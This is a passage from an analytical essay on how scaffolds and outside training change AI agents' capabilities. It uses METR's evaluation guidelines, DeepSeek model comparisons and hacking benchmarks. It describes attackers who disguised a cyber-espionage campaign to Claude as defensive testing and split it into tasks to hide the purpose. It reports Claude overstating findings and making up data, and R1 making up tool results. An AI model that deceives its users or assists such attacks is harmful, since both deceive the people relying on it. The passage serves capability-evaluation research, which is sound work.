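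This scaffold effect is large, but it comes from two features that OpenAI built, not from an outsider's work. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and condensed histories. The standard harness removed a kind of memory the model had learned to rely on, and OpenAI's harness restored it. API customers can switch the features on but can't read the hidden reasoning or rebuild it elsewhere, so a developer who wanted to withhold agency could choose not to offer the features. This would not work with an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model can save everything it writes.

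The 62.7% is closer to what an outsider can do alone, since ARC Prize designed the standard harness and deliberately kept it minimal, but the model had still received extensive agent training. Comparing scores from different harnesses has also caused confusion about progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

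Outsiders have managed smaller improvements on the same games. Besides the instruction to stop and report difficulties, Rodionov tested having a short script, instead of the agent, decide when to restart a lost game. The agent's instructions already explained when to restart, but it did not follow them reliably. The script closed between 34% and 60% of the performance gap between a general agent and one that Rodionov had built specifically for ARC-AGI-3.

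### Testing with a margin

A company or institute that tests a model for dangerous abilities wants to know what the model could do in the best scaffold anyone is likely to build, but it can try only a few. Suppose it used the GAIA questions as its test and considered a model dangerous if it scored above 80%. Opus 4.7 would look safe in the plain loop, where it scored 56%, but would count as dangerous in the three-role scaffold, where it scored 84%.

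METR published guidelines for this problem in March 2024. It advised evaluators to use the best scaffold available, with at least written-out reasoning, a command line and some way of managing long records. If evaluators have several versions, they should use whichever scores highest. They should then read the failed runs and sort the failures by how easily someone else could fix them.

METR calls a failure spurious if a small amount of training, a better prompt or a bug fix would remove it on almost any task. For example, an agent might submit its answer without checking it, even with plenty of budget left. Evaluators should repair such failures or count the runs as successes. A failure is real if it has no obvious fix, as when a model forgets its goal or can't use information from earlier in the record. Evaluators should try to reduce real failures on a set of practice tasks, and may count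 any that remain as failures in the final test. METR's third category covers problems like checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out. These are easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix might cause trouble on another.

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough to cover what further elicitation might achieve. The guidelines don't set a standard margin, and the later studies show why it would be hard to choose one. A margin of 5 points would have been more than enough for some of the models on *SWE-Bench Pro V2* but far too small for GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold, which is cheap and shows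 whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold.

The European Commission says the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. Most firms that only build scaffolds around those models are unlikely to be among them, so the model developers have to allow for what these firms might build.

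In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to give a model at least basic fine-tuning for tool use and "general agency" before testing it, because someone might do the same to a stolen or openly released copy. It lists insufficient training of this kind as one cause of spurious failures, which evaluators should fix. To find out what outsiders could make of its reasoning model, a developer that withholds agency would therefore have to make a private copy and add some of the training it had decided to leave out.

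## Similar models with and without agent training

Comparing scaffolds around one agent-trained model shows only how much the scaffold matters. Measuring the effect of agent training requires comparing two versions of the same model, only one of which has had that training.

A fair test would start with two copies of a strong reasoning model. The developer trains one copy on long tasks with tools and leaves the other unchanged. Outsiders get the unchanged copy, a set of practice tasks and a few months to build the best scaffold they can. The trained copy runs in whatever scaffold suits it. Both copies then attempt the same new tasks on the same budget.

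The two copies should score about the same on plain questions, because otherwise a gap in reasoning could be mistaken for a gap in agency. The test should also include some tasks unlike those in the agent training, since a model that has practised thousands of software repairs may be better at software repair without being a better agent in general. Most importantly, the outsiders have to work hard on the copy without agent training, because a low score after only an afternoon's work may reflect the lack of time spent on it.

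A simple way to summarise the result is the share of the trained copy's score that the untrained copy reaches:

$$\text{share} = \frac{S_0}{S_1}$$

Here $S_0$ is the success rate of the scaffolded model without agent training, and $S_1$ is the success rate of the trained one. If the models solve 30% and 40% of the tasks respectively, the share is 75%. The share depends on the tasks, since it will be close to 100% on easy ones whatever the training did.

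This test is rarely possible with current models, because developers seldom release a copy without agent training. Even a raw model is probably less suitable than one from 2023, since the web text it learns from now includes records of agents at work. The available evidence comes from comparisons that meet some of the test's conditions.

### Raw GPT-4 and its trained versions

The clearest early case is an experiment that METR published in March 2024. METR tested the raw version of GPT-4, which had only been trained to continue text, and the versions that OpenAI released in March and June 2023 after further training. All of them ran in the same simple loop, with Bash and Python as the only tools. The test had 195 tasks, such as repairing a fault on a server, copying a game from a web service and estimating a quantity without internet access. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens.

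Raw GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time and the June version 30%. METR then improved the scaffold around the June version. It switched to OpenAI's structured format for tool calls and added tools for browsing, editing files and organising the model's reasoning. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step and a second model chose among them. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. OpenAI's training had raised the success rate by about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold.

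METR also tried AutoGPT and a ready-made loop from LangChain, a popular software library. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simple loop with the same model. An outsider who uses a well-known scaffold may therefore get worse results from a model than someone who carefully writes a short one.

METR took the results as tentative evidence that outsiders can't easily make a model much more capable once its developer has competently fine-tuned it for agency. Of its several caveats, the most important is that it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and thought better results were probably possible. It had also dropped some kinds of task on which an agent built from a later GPT-4 model never succeeded, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. On the other hand, METR's own improvements might have achieved more with full access to the weights, and it left many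 obvious techniques untried.

This result is hard to apply to the dispute about withholding agency, mainly because the training OpenAI added in 2023 was mostly for following instructions and holding a conversation. Without such training, a model given a description of a task may simply continue with a description of another task. A developer who withholds agency would still teach its model to follow instructions, because people could hardly use it otherwise. Much of the jump from 5% to 30% therefore comes from training that would already be in the model an outsider starts with.

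By current standards, the GPT-4 of June 2023 looks more like a model without agent training than one with it. If so, METR's 8 points are an estimate of how little a good scaffold adds to such a model. But this GPT-4 had no long reasoning training either, and about 61% of the score came from tasks that mostly tested question answering and reasoning, so the result is weaker evidence about long tasks. METR's best scaffold also involved some training, because it chose among the eight actions using a copy of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

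### DeepSeek before and after agent training

A more recent comparison uses two DeepSeek models from the V3 family. R1-0528 is the May 2025 update of the reasoning model R1. V3.1 followed in August, with further training for tool use and multi-step tasks. DeepSeek (2025) called it "our first step toward the agent era". V3.1 can write out its reasoning before it answers (thinking mode) or answer directly (non-thinking mode).

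DeepSeek published the following scores with V3.1's weights. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. V3-0324 is an earlier model without R1's reasoning training. Scores are percentages, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Test | V3-0324 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | R1-0528 as a share of V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
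| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 51.3 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 68.4 | 81.0 | 80.1 | 101% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 43.0 | 73.3 | 74.8 | 98% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 45.4 | 44.6 | 66.0 | 68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 29.3 | 30.5 | 54.5 | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench | 13.3 | 5.7 | 31.3 | 18% |
| BrowseComp | no score | 8.9 | 30.0 | 30% |

R1-0528 and V3.1 are nearly equal on questions that a model answers in one response, but V3.1 is far ahead on agent tasks. R1-0528 also did no better than V3-0324 on SWE-bench Verified and worse on Terminal-Bench, although it was much better at mathematics. If reasoning ability carried over easily into a tool loop, R1-0528 should have beaten V3-0324 on both agent benchmarks.

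V3.1 made better use of tools than R1-0528 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Access to web search and Python raised R1-0528's score from 17.7% to 24.8%, a gain of about 7 points, and V3.1's from 15.9% to 29.8%, a gain of about 14.

The shares of 68%, 18% and 30% seem to imply that agent training matters far more for some tasks than for others, but they could all come from a similar difference in reliability. Suppose, as in the earlier arithmetic about long tasks, that any uncorrected error makes an attempt fail. If the rates of uncorrected error per step are $e_0$ without agent training and $e_1$ with it, and both are small, then

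$$\frac{e_0}{e_1} \approx \frac{\ln S_0}{\ln S_1}$$

This ratio is about 1.9 for SWE-bench Verified, 2.5 for Terminal-Bench and 2.0 for BrowseComp. On each test, R1-0528 did about as well as a model that leaves roughly twice as many errors uncorrected as V3.1. On repairs twice as long as those in SWE-bench Verified, the same difference would reduce R1-0528's share from 68% to about 46%. The calculation is rough because real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, but it shows why a share measured on short tasks may overstate the share on long ones.

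### What else differed between the DeepSeek models

The comparison is far from fair. DeepSeek produced the figures itself, in a document promoting V3.1, and had no reason to look for the best scaffold for R1-0528. It had also trained V3.1's underlying model on about 840 billion more tokens to improve its handling of long documents. A model that handles long documents better will probably also handle a long record of its own actions better, even without agent training.

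V3.1's scores on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench come from non-thinking mode, while its scores on mathematics, science, programming and search in the table come from thinking mode. V3-0324 is a closer match for non-thinking mode because it doesn't reason at length either. It reached about 69% of V3.1's score on SWE-bench Verified, 54% on the multilingual version and 42% on Terminal-Bench. But V3.1 in non-thinking mode also scored higher on single-response programming, 56.4% against 43.0%, so agent training probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

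For the search tests, DeepSeek ran R1-0528 in a workflow with predetermined steps, which is a natural way to scaffold a model that hasn't learned to plan its own searches. R1-0528 reached 30% of V3.1's score on BrowseComp but 73% on the Chinese version of the test.

R1-0528's very low score on Terminal-Bench may also be partly due to the scaffold. *DeepSeek-V3.2* explains that R1's standard setup discards the model's reasoning whenever a new message arrives. In a tool loop, this causes the same problem that GPT-5.6 Sol had on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek changed this for its later models, but the change doesn't work fully with scaffolds that present tool results as user messages. The paper gives Terminus as an example and recommends non-thinking models for such scaffolds. DeepSeek had used an early version of Terminus to test R1-0528 on Terminal-Bench, so a careful outsider might have got a better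 score with a different scaffold.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same two models and found smaller gaps. On SWE-bench Verified, R1-0528 scored 44.6%, the same as in DeepSeek's test, but V3.1 scored 54.8% instead of 66.0%. That raises R1-0528's share of V3.1's score to 81%. DeepSeek had used its own internal scaffold, which may have suited V3.1 unusually well. CAISI doesn't necessarily look for each model's best scaffold either. Its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, for example, used a standard ReAct loop with fixed token budgets.

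The gaps were smaller still on hacking tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, R1-0528 scored 35.5% and V3.1 scored 40.0%. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known software flaws, they scored 36.0% and 36.7%. R1-0528 therefore reached about 89% of V3.1's score on the first test and 98% on the second, so a developer who had released R1-0528 and withheld V3.1's extra training would have done little to limit hacking of this kind. Agent training aimed at hacking might have produced a larger gap.

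CAISI also tested the original R1 from January 2025, which scored 25.4% on SWE-bench Verified and 16.7% on Cybench. The May update, R1-0528, was much better as an agent, and its score on one set of mathematics problems rose from 58.3% to 73.3%. Better reasoning may have improved its performance as an agent. DeepSeek may also have trained the update to use tools, since its detailed account of R1's training covers the original model and not the update. If it did, R1-0528 doesn't show how a model performs without agent training, and the shares overstate what scaffolding alone can do.

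### What the added training changed

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes an experiment that controls for more of these differences. DeepSeek took a partly trained version of V3.2 and gave it reinforcement learning only on artificial agent tasks, without long reasoning. Most of these tasks were hard to solve but easy for a program to check, such as planning a three-day trip that meets conditions on hotels, restaurants and spending. The trained model did substantially better than its starting point on three tool-use tests set in environments it had not trained in.

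An experimental model trained to use tools only for programming and web search did not improve on those tests. Agent training can therefore carry over to unfamiliar tools, but it seems to need variety. This may help explain why V3.1 improved so much at software repair but was barely better than R1-0528 at hacking.

Before the main training, DeepSeek had to get the model to reason and use tools in the same attempt. It had separate examples of reasoning and tool use, and it used a carefully written prompt to get the model to combine the two abilities. The model did so only occasionally, but this was enough for reinforcement learning to build on. An outsider's scaffold also relies on such prompts, and without the training that follows, the model may combine the two only some of the time. The comparison is imperfect, because the starting model had already seen examples of tool use and DeepSeek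 was not trying to build the best scaffold for it.

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), an independent study of simulated office tasks, also found V3.1 much better than the original V3. It credits the agent training because the two models have the same architecture, but the extra pretraining could also explain the difference. V3.1 checked its assumptions before acting and investigated suspicious results, such as a query that returned zero. The study attributes V3.1's advantage to recognising and correcting errors rather than avoiding them, as the training view would predict.

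### What testers got out of R1 and o1

METR tried to turn DeepSeek's early models into agents from outside, which is closer to what a third party would do. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* puts the time horizon of the original R1 at about 35 minutes and that of V3, which lacked R1's long reasoning training, at about 33. R1 beat V3 by 30 and 38 percentage points on two tests of programming problems, so METR was surprised that the reasoning training made so little difference to the time horizon. R1 also did much worse than the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which did not reason at length before answering.

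R1 had no built-in format for tool calls, so METR told it to put each command in a marked block and ran only the first block if there were several. METR used a version of Triframe in which only three of the six commands proposed at each step were based on the model's plan. The scaffold also left R1's earlier reasoning out of the record. METR found that these changes helped on its practice tasks, but DeepSeek later concluded that discarding earlier reasoning wastes effort in a tool loop.

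Some of R1's remaining failures look like ones a scaffold could handle. R1 sometimes returned no command or several at once, and a scaffold can send a reminder when that happens. It also sometimes described a tool call in its reasoning and then made up the result. A scaffold could cut the text off at the call and insert the real output.

Other failures would be harder to fix. R1 was bad at recovering from its mistakes and could fail to debug its own code over several attempts. METR thought R1 might have done better by starting again. A scaffold could force it to restart, but would need some way to detect when it should. METR also speculated that basic agent training could improve R1 significantly. METR had noticeably improved performance in less than a week of work on the scaffold, so outsiders could probably have achieved more than 35 minutes.

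Reasoning made a larger difference in OpenAI's models. In METR's tests, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, was well ahead of GPT-4o, with a much wider lead than R1 had over V3. Some of this took outside work, as METR's researchers reported that a few days of human effort had substantially improved o1-preview as an agent. After its release, scaffolds such as AIDE, designed for machine-learning work, substantially improved its programming too, although METR had seen no breakthrough from scaffolding.

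METR could not confidently set an upper limit on what these early models could do, partly because so many of their failures looked fixable. One of its researchers estimated that, in previous models, a little effort could fix about half of the problems METR classed as spurious. This is consistent with concerns about outside scaffolding, since outsiders have much more time than METR had to fix such problems. However, OpenAI has published less about o1-preview's training than DeepSeek has about R1's, so it is hard to tell how much practice with tools o1-preview had already had.

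Government testers had a similar experience with the full o1 model. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes, received an early version that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. After these changes, o1 solved 45% of Cybench's tasks at least once in ten attempts, while the best of the other models solved 35%. On a separate British set of hacking challenges, o1 scored 79% on the easier tasks, against 90% for the best comparison model, and both scored 46% on the harder ones.

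A few repairs to the scaffold were therefore enough to make a model that reasoned well but used tools poorly competitive with the best agents of late 2024. The institutes thought a version of o1 better optimised for tool use might do better still. They had no such version to test, so their results can't show how much of the possible improvement the repairs achieved.

### A reasoning model released without tools

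In December 2025, DeepSeek released two models that allow something closer to a fair test. V3.2's training included about 85,000 agent tasks, mostly web search or software repair. According to the paper *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek trained V3.2-Speciale only on reasoning data, with a weaker penalty for long answers, to see what longer thinking could achieve.

DeepSeek held back tools as well. Its launch announcement, also titled *DeepSeek-V3.2*, offered Speciale through a temporary API with no tool calls. People who run the model themselves don't get tool calling either, according to the guide to *DeepSeek-V3.2* from SGLang, a program for serving models. DeepSeek gave no safety reason for any of this, but the result is much like what a developer who withholds agency would release.

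Speciale was a better reasoner than V3.2, scoring 96.0% against 93.1% on AIME 2025 and 30.6% against 25.1% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. It used about 23,000 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 16,000 for V3.2. DeepSeek published agent scores only for V3.2.

The company Artificial Analysis tested Speciale as an agent anyway. It scored 34.8% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks, according to Design for Online's *DeepSeek*, a web page that reproduces the company's data. Dataconomy's *DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale* gives the same figure. V3.2 scored 35.6%, according to Artificial Analysis data cited in *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a study from a Japanese hospital. On these numbers, the model without agent training reached about 98% of the trained model's score.

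This result is the strongest evidence so far that outsiders can restore what a developer withholds, and it looks very different from R1-0528's 18% on the original Terminal-Bench. Speciale could evidently be tested even though it lacks a tool-call feature.

Still, a single benchmark is weak evidence, and this one may not be very sensitive. Design for Online also lists a score of 32.6% for V3.2, apparently in its non-thinking mode. In that mode V3.2 got only 59% on AIME 2025, while Speciale got 96.7% in the same company's tests. If such a large difference in mathematical reasoning changes the Terminal-Bench Hard score by only about two points, the benchmark might not show a large difference in agent skills either. Speciale's stronger reasoning may also have compensated for weaker agent skills.

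The test conditions may have lowered V3.2's score too. *The LLENS Platform* notes that evaluators limited V3.2's output to 20,480 tokens. V3.2's performance also depends on its scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a different version of the test, DeepSeek measured scores of 46.4% in Claude Code with thinking on and 39.3% in Terminus with thinking off. A scaffold that discarded V3.2's reasoning between actions would have removed context the model had learned to use.

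Artificial Analysis also combines its agent tests into an index, on which V3.2, the model with agent training, scores 55.8 and Speciale scores 34.8. These scores are not directly comparable. V3.2's is the average of its results on Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench, a test of simulated customer service, while Speciale's is its Terminal-Bench Hard result alone because it has no τ²-Bench score. An outsider could test Speciale on τ²-Bench with the method METR used for R1, describing the tools in the prompt and extracting the calls from the model's text.

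## What security researchers' scaffolds have shown

Outsiders have worked hardest to make models act in the field of computer security. They often measure progress with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program or system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Some of their scaffolds have produced very large gains, even with models that had little agent training. But hacking suits scaffolds unusually well, so the gains may not carry over to other kinds of work.

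### Why hacking suits a scaffold

An attacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, because the program crashes or a protected file opens. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of check a strong verifier. Many tasks also allow unlimited retries, since an attacker can copy the program to a private machine and test attacks there. A successful attack can earn enough to cover the cost of the failed ones.

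If an agent has a 10% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the scaffold has no way to check which attempt worked, it can only pick one at random, and its chance of picking a successful attempt is still 10%.

An unreliable check falls in between. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and also a share $f$ of the wrong ones, and the scaffold keeps trying until the checker accepts something. The chance that the accepted answer is right is

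$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct and the checker accepts every correct answer, an accepted answer is correct about 92% of the time when the checker also accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, but only 36% of the time when it accepts one in five. More attempts can't raise either percentage, so a scaffold for a task without a good check soon stops benefiting from extra computation.

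Feedback also helps within a single attempt. On InterCode-CTF, a widely used set of 100 beginner-level exercises, the agent learns immediately whether a flag is right and can revise its approach, as *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) describes. This feedback catches some errors that the model would otherwise have to notice.

### Early gains with general-purpose models

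In early 2024, Meta published a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2 and concluded that language models were poor at exploiting software flaws. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard because it gave the model a whole source file and required a single answer, with no room to reason or try anything out. Their own scaffold, Naptime, let the model browse the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger. It also checked automatically whether a reported success was real. The model could make several separate attempts of up to 16 steps each.

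On one group of tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 in Meta's report to 0.71 on a single attempt in Naptime and 1.00 within ten. Retries alone could not have produced this gain, since twenty attempts with Meta's original prompt scored only 0.20. On a harder group, after Glazunov and Brand had removed an unintended easy solution, a single attempt scored 0.32 in Naptime and 0.26 with the plain prompt and the same improved crash detection. With twenty attempts each, the gap widened to 0.55 against 0.32.

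Naptime did little for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.21 on the first group with twenty attempts, compared with 0.19 without the scaffold. Glazunov and Brand explain that smaller models struggled to chain several tool calls reliably. Some problems were easier to fix. Adding one sentence that explained the goal raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, got similar results with a simpler scaffold. Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 29% of the InterCode-CTF tasks it attempted, and another team had reached 72% with a more elaborate scaffold. Palisade's agent solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%), using a ReAct loop, a planning step and up to five attempts.

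Part of the lead over the 72% comes from the choice of tasks. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 of the 100 tasks, mostly because those tasks needed internet resources that were unavailable, while the earlier team was scored on all of them. On the smaller set, the earlier team could have scored as high as 85%. The models had probably also seen some of the tasks in training, since an agent sometimes guessed flags that belonged to other tasks.

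In the winning design, GPT-4o took the actions and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview wrote the plan, making it a small trial of an agent that consults a stronger reasoner. This agent solved 81 tasks. It solved 79 when GPT-4o also wrote the plan, and 71 when the smaller GPT-4o mini took the actions instead of GPT-4o. The choice of acting model therefore mattered more than the choice of planning model, although a score so close to the maximum left little room for a better plan to help.

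Developers had trained all these models to follow instructions, and Glazunov and Brand deliberately chose models that could already use tools. The models had probably had far less training on long tasks than current ones, though their developers have published too little to be sure. People did not steer the individual attempts, but they did a lot of work beforehand. Palisade's researchers spent weeks reading logs, installing software that the agent had tried to use and adjusting the design, and the agent's score rose steadily as they worked.

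Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, moved from exercises to real software. Willison (2024) reported in November that the system, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, had found an unknown flaw in the database program SQLite in time for it to be fixed before release. The approach suits searches for variants of known flaws, where the model can use earlier discoveries as a guide. The team called its results highly experimental, in a passage quoted in Hasnain's *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, and thought that a fuzzer (a program that bombards software with generated inputs) built for that target would probably do at least as well.

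### What 36 dollars can add

Palisade's researchers had no time limit, but Wei and colleagues asked how much an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model trained mainly to write code. The attacker could use only the guidance that came from the exercises themselves, without a stronger model or human hints.

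With one attempt of up to 20 steps at each task, the agent solved 58% of a test set of 36 InterCode-CTF tasks. The best method raised this to above 80% by having the model read the record of each failed attempt and add advice to the prompt for the next one. This worked better than trying again without advice, and required only one extra call to the model per attempt.

The comparison is between the success rate on a single attempt and the rate of succeeding at least once in several attempts. If every task had the same 58% chance of success and attempts were independent, a second attempt alone would raise the success rate to about 82%. A second attempt would help less than that in practice because real tasks differ in difficulty, but the arithmetic suggests that much of the gain came from allowing retries.

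When attackers can't retry, for example because a login page locks an account after several failures, only preparation helps. Wei and colleagues let the model redesign its own workflow on 54 practice tasks, and also fine-tuned it on 33 of its own successful runs. Both methods improved its first attempts at new tasks, but they used more computation than retrying, and the workflow search was erratic. Giving the agent more steps helped only up to a point, because it often got stuck repeating the same command, much as AutoGPT had.

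### Whether cheap models can match Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's own scaffold was fairly simple. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a critique by a security practitioner, Anthropic's researchers ran the model in Claude Code with a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a flaw.

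AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing security flaws, replied that the system around a model matters more than the model. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that he gave eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, the pieces of code that contained flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one worked out the full reasoning behind a subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

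Fort assumed that a good scaffold would find the right piece of code, and tested whether models could then recognise the flaw in it. Each model answered in a single reply, without tools, so the test depended little on agent training. DeepSeek R1, whose published training consisted of single responses, recognised the FreeBSD flaw as easily as the others.

Critics objected that this skipped the hard part. The OpenBSD prompt included a hint about what to look for. The models also raised false alarms when Fort later showed them the repaired FreeBSD code. Commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* counted 12 false alarms in 18 runs. At that rate, a search through a thousand harmless functions would produce about 670 false alarms. Repaired code closely resembles the flawed version, so ordinary code should cause fewer false alarms, but someone would still have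 to sort through them.

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which also sells security software, tested the objection with five models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528, and eight runs each. None of the models fully described either flaw when given the whole file and no hints. When given only the relevant function, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw and part of how it worked every time. Semgrep concluded that finding a flaw is far harder than confirming one. But the models did better when an ordinary program first picked out suspicious places to examine, which supports Fort's view that a scaffold can take over part of the search.

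In *System Over Model*, Fort then tried a search without preselected code. A program sent each of about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD to GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. For each file, the model described the code, looked for flaws and reviewed its own findings sceptically. It never chose where to look next or ran anything, so the system had almost no agency. Hundreds of candidate flaws survived the review. People examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of the bugs. All of AISLE's scans and tests that weekend cost less than $100 in API fees.

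In separate tests, GPT-5.4-nano found the showcased FreeBSD flaw in two of three runs. Fort did not report rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw. People and stronger assistants also did the final sorting, the step where the cheap models had looked weakest. Even so, this kind of search is a serious problem for withholding agency, because the program only needs the model to answer questions.

AISLE's commercial system offers stronger evidence than these simple experiments. It found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, while Mythos found one, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But few programs have been checked as much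 as curl. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points to Firefox, where Mythos accounted for 271 of the 423 security fixes in April 2026.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, because spending on the search had risen sharply at the same time. The review found that Mythos was clearly better at turning known flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the trend. Fort also thinks models like Mythos are distinctly better at building attacks, although he expects that giving the cheaper models tools would narrow the gap.

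The difference makes sense if a scaffold helps mainly by dividing up the work. A program can search thousands of files for flaws separately, but building an attack is harder to divide because each step depends on the result of the last. Anthropic says it did not train Mythos specifically for these skills, and attributes them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer who withheld agency would still be improving coding and reasoning.

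### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described attackers who had built their own scaffold around Claude. Anthropic identified them as a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*.

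The attackers used Claude Code, so the model already had agent training and came in a product designed to let it act, but they still put much of the long-term organisation into their own software. Anthropic, quoted in Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, says this framework split each attack into smaller technical tasks, tracked its progress, decided when to move to the next phase and combined the results of many sessions. A model without agent training might have managed some of those tasks too, though the published accounts don't make clear how difficult each one was. The attackers told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and splitting up the work also helped to hide its real purpose.

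People set the goals and stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign, according to the same article. They also had to deal with Claude often overstating its findings and sometimes making up data. It is easy to test whether a stolen password works, but checking a claim that a document is valuable may require a person to read it.

Outside experts doubted that the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic suggested. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the security researcher Katerina Mitrokotsa calls it "a hybrid model", with the AI working under human direction. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) reports that many people in the industry thought the AI's role was unclear.

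The attackers succeeded against only a minority of their targets, but a low success rate matters less to an attacker who needs only one victim. If they can't retry against one organisation, they can try another.

The design does not require a state's resources either. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had built a similar framework around a publicly available version of ChatGPT, and it automated large parts of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop.

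### Tasks without a flag

Even within security, exercises are easier than real work. Glazunov and Brand note that an isolated challenge always contains a bug, while much of a researcher's job is deciding where to look. Exercises also run in containers, which a program can reset after each attempt. *InterCode* (2023) calls containers essential because some of the actions required could irreversibly damage a real system. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reported that the publicly available models it examined struggled in open-ended or noisy environments and relied on people to organise the work and correct errors. Newer models have improved. Epoch AI reports that Mythos completed the entire attack in three of ten attempts on one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, while every other model failed all ten.

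*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared attack and defence directly. On Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, success kept rising as agents spent more on each task. On investigations of past attacks, where an agent searches records to work out what happened, the strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls. An investigator gets no flag to confirm an answer, so this difference is roughly what one would expect if extra attempts help because agents can check their answers. The investigations may also simply have needed fewer steps.

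Outside security, the closest match is work that a program can check and repeat, such as repairing software that has good tests. The same effort would probably add less to an agent that writes market reports or negotiates contracts. Some of the behaviour that most worries people about loss of control gives even less feedback. An agent trying to avoid notice gets no confirmation that it has gone unnoticed, and its first clear feedback may be the failure that ends the attempt.

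## When outsiders do the agent training themselves

An outsider who has downloaded a model's weights can give the model the agent training that its developer left out. Usually, the outsider records an agent's successful runs on tasks that a program can check, trains the model to copy those runs, and then trains it further with reinforcement learning. Several open projects have published their data and costs, mostly for software repair, where the software's own tests can check the result.

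### Making the tasks

A training task for software repair needs a copy of a project with a fault in it, the other software the project depends on, and tests that fail until someone removes the fault. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early public collection of 2,438 such tasks, built from real bug reports in 11 Python projects. Setting up and checking the old software the projects depended on took about 200 hours of human work.

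In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) started with projects that already ran, used programs and language models to insert bugs, and kept the bugs that broke a test. This produced 50,000 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most expensive of these collections and covers the most projects. The team spent $891,000 on 45,320 environments drawn from more than 12,000 projects. They published all of them, so other outsiders can use the same tasks without paying to build them.

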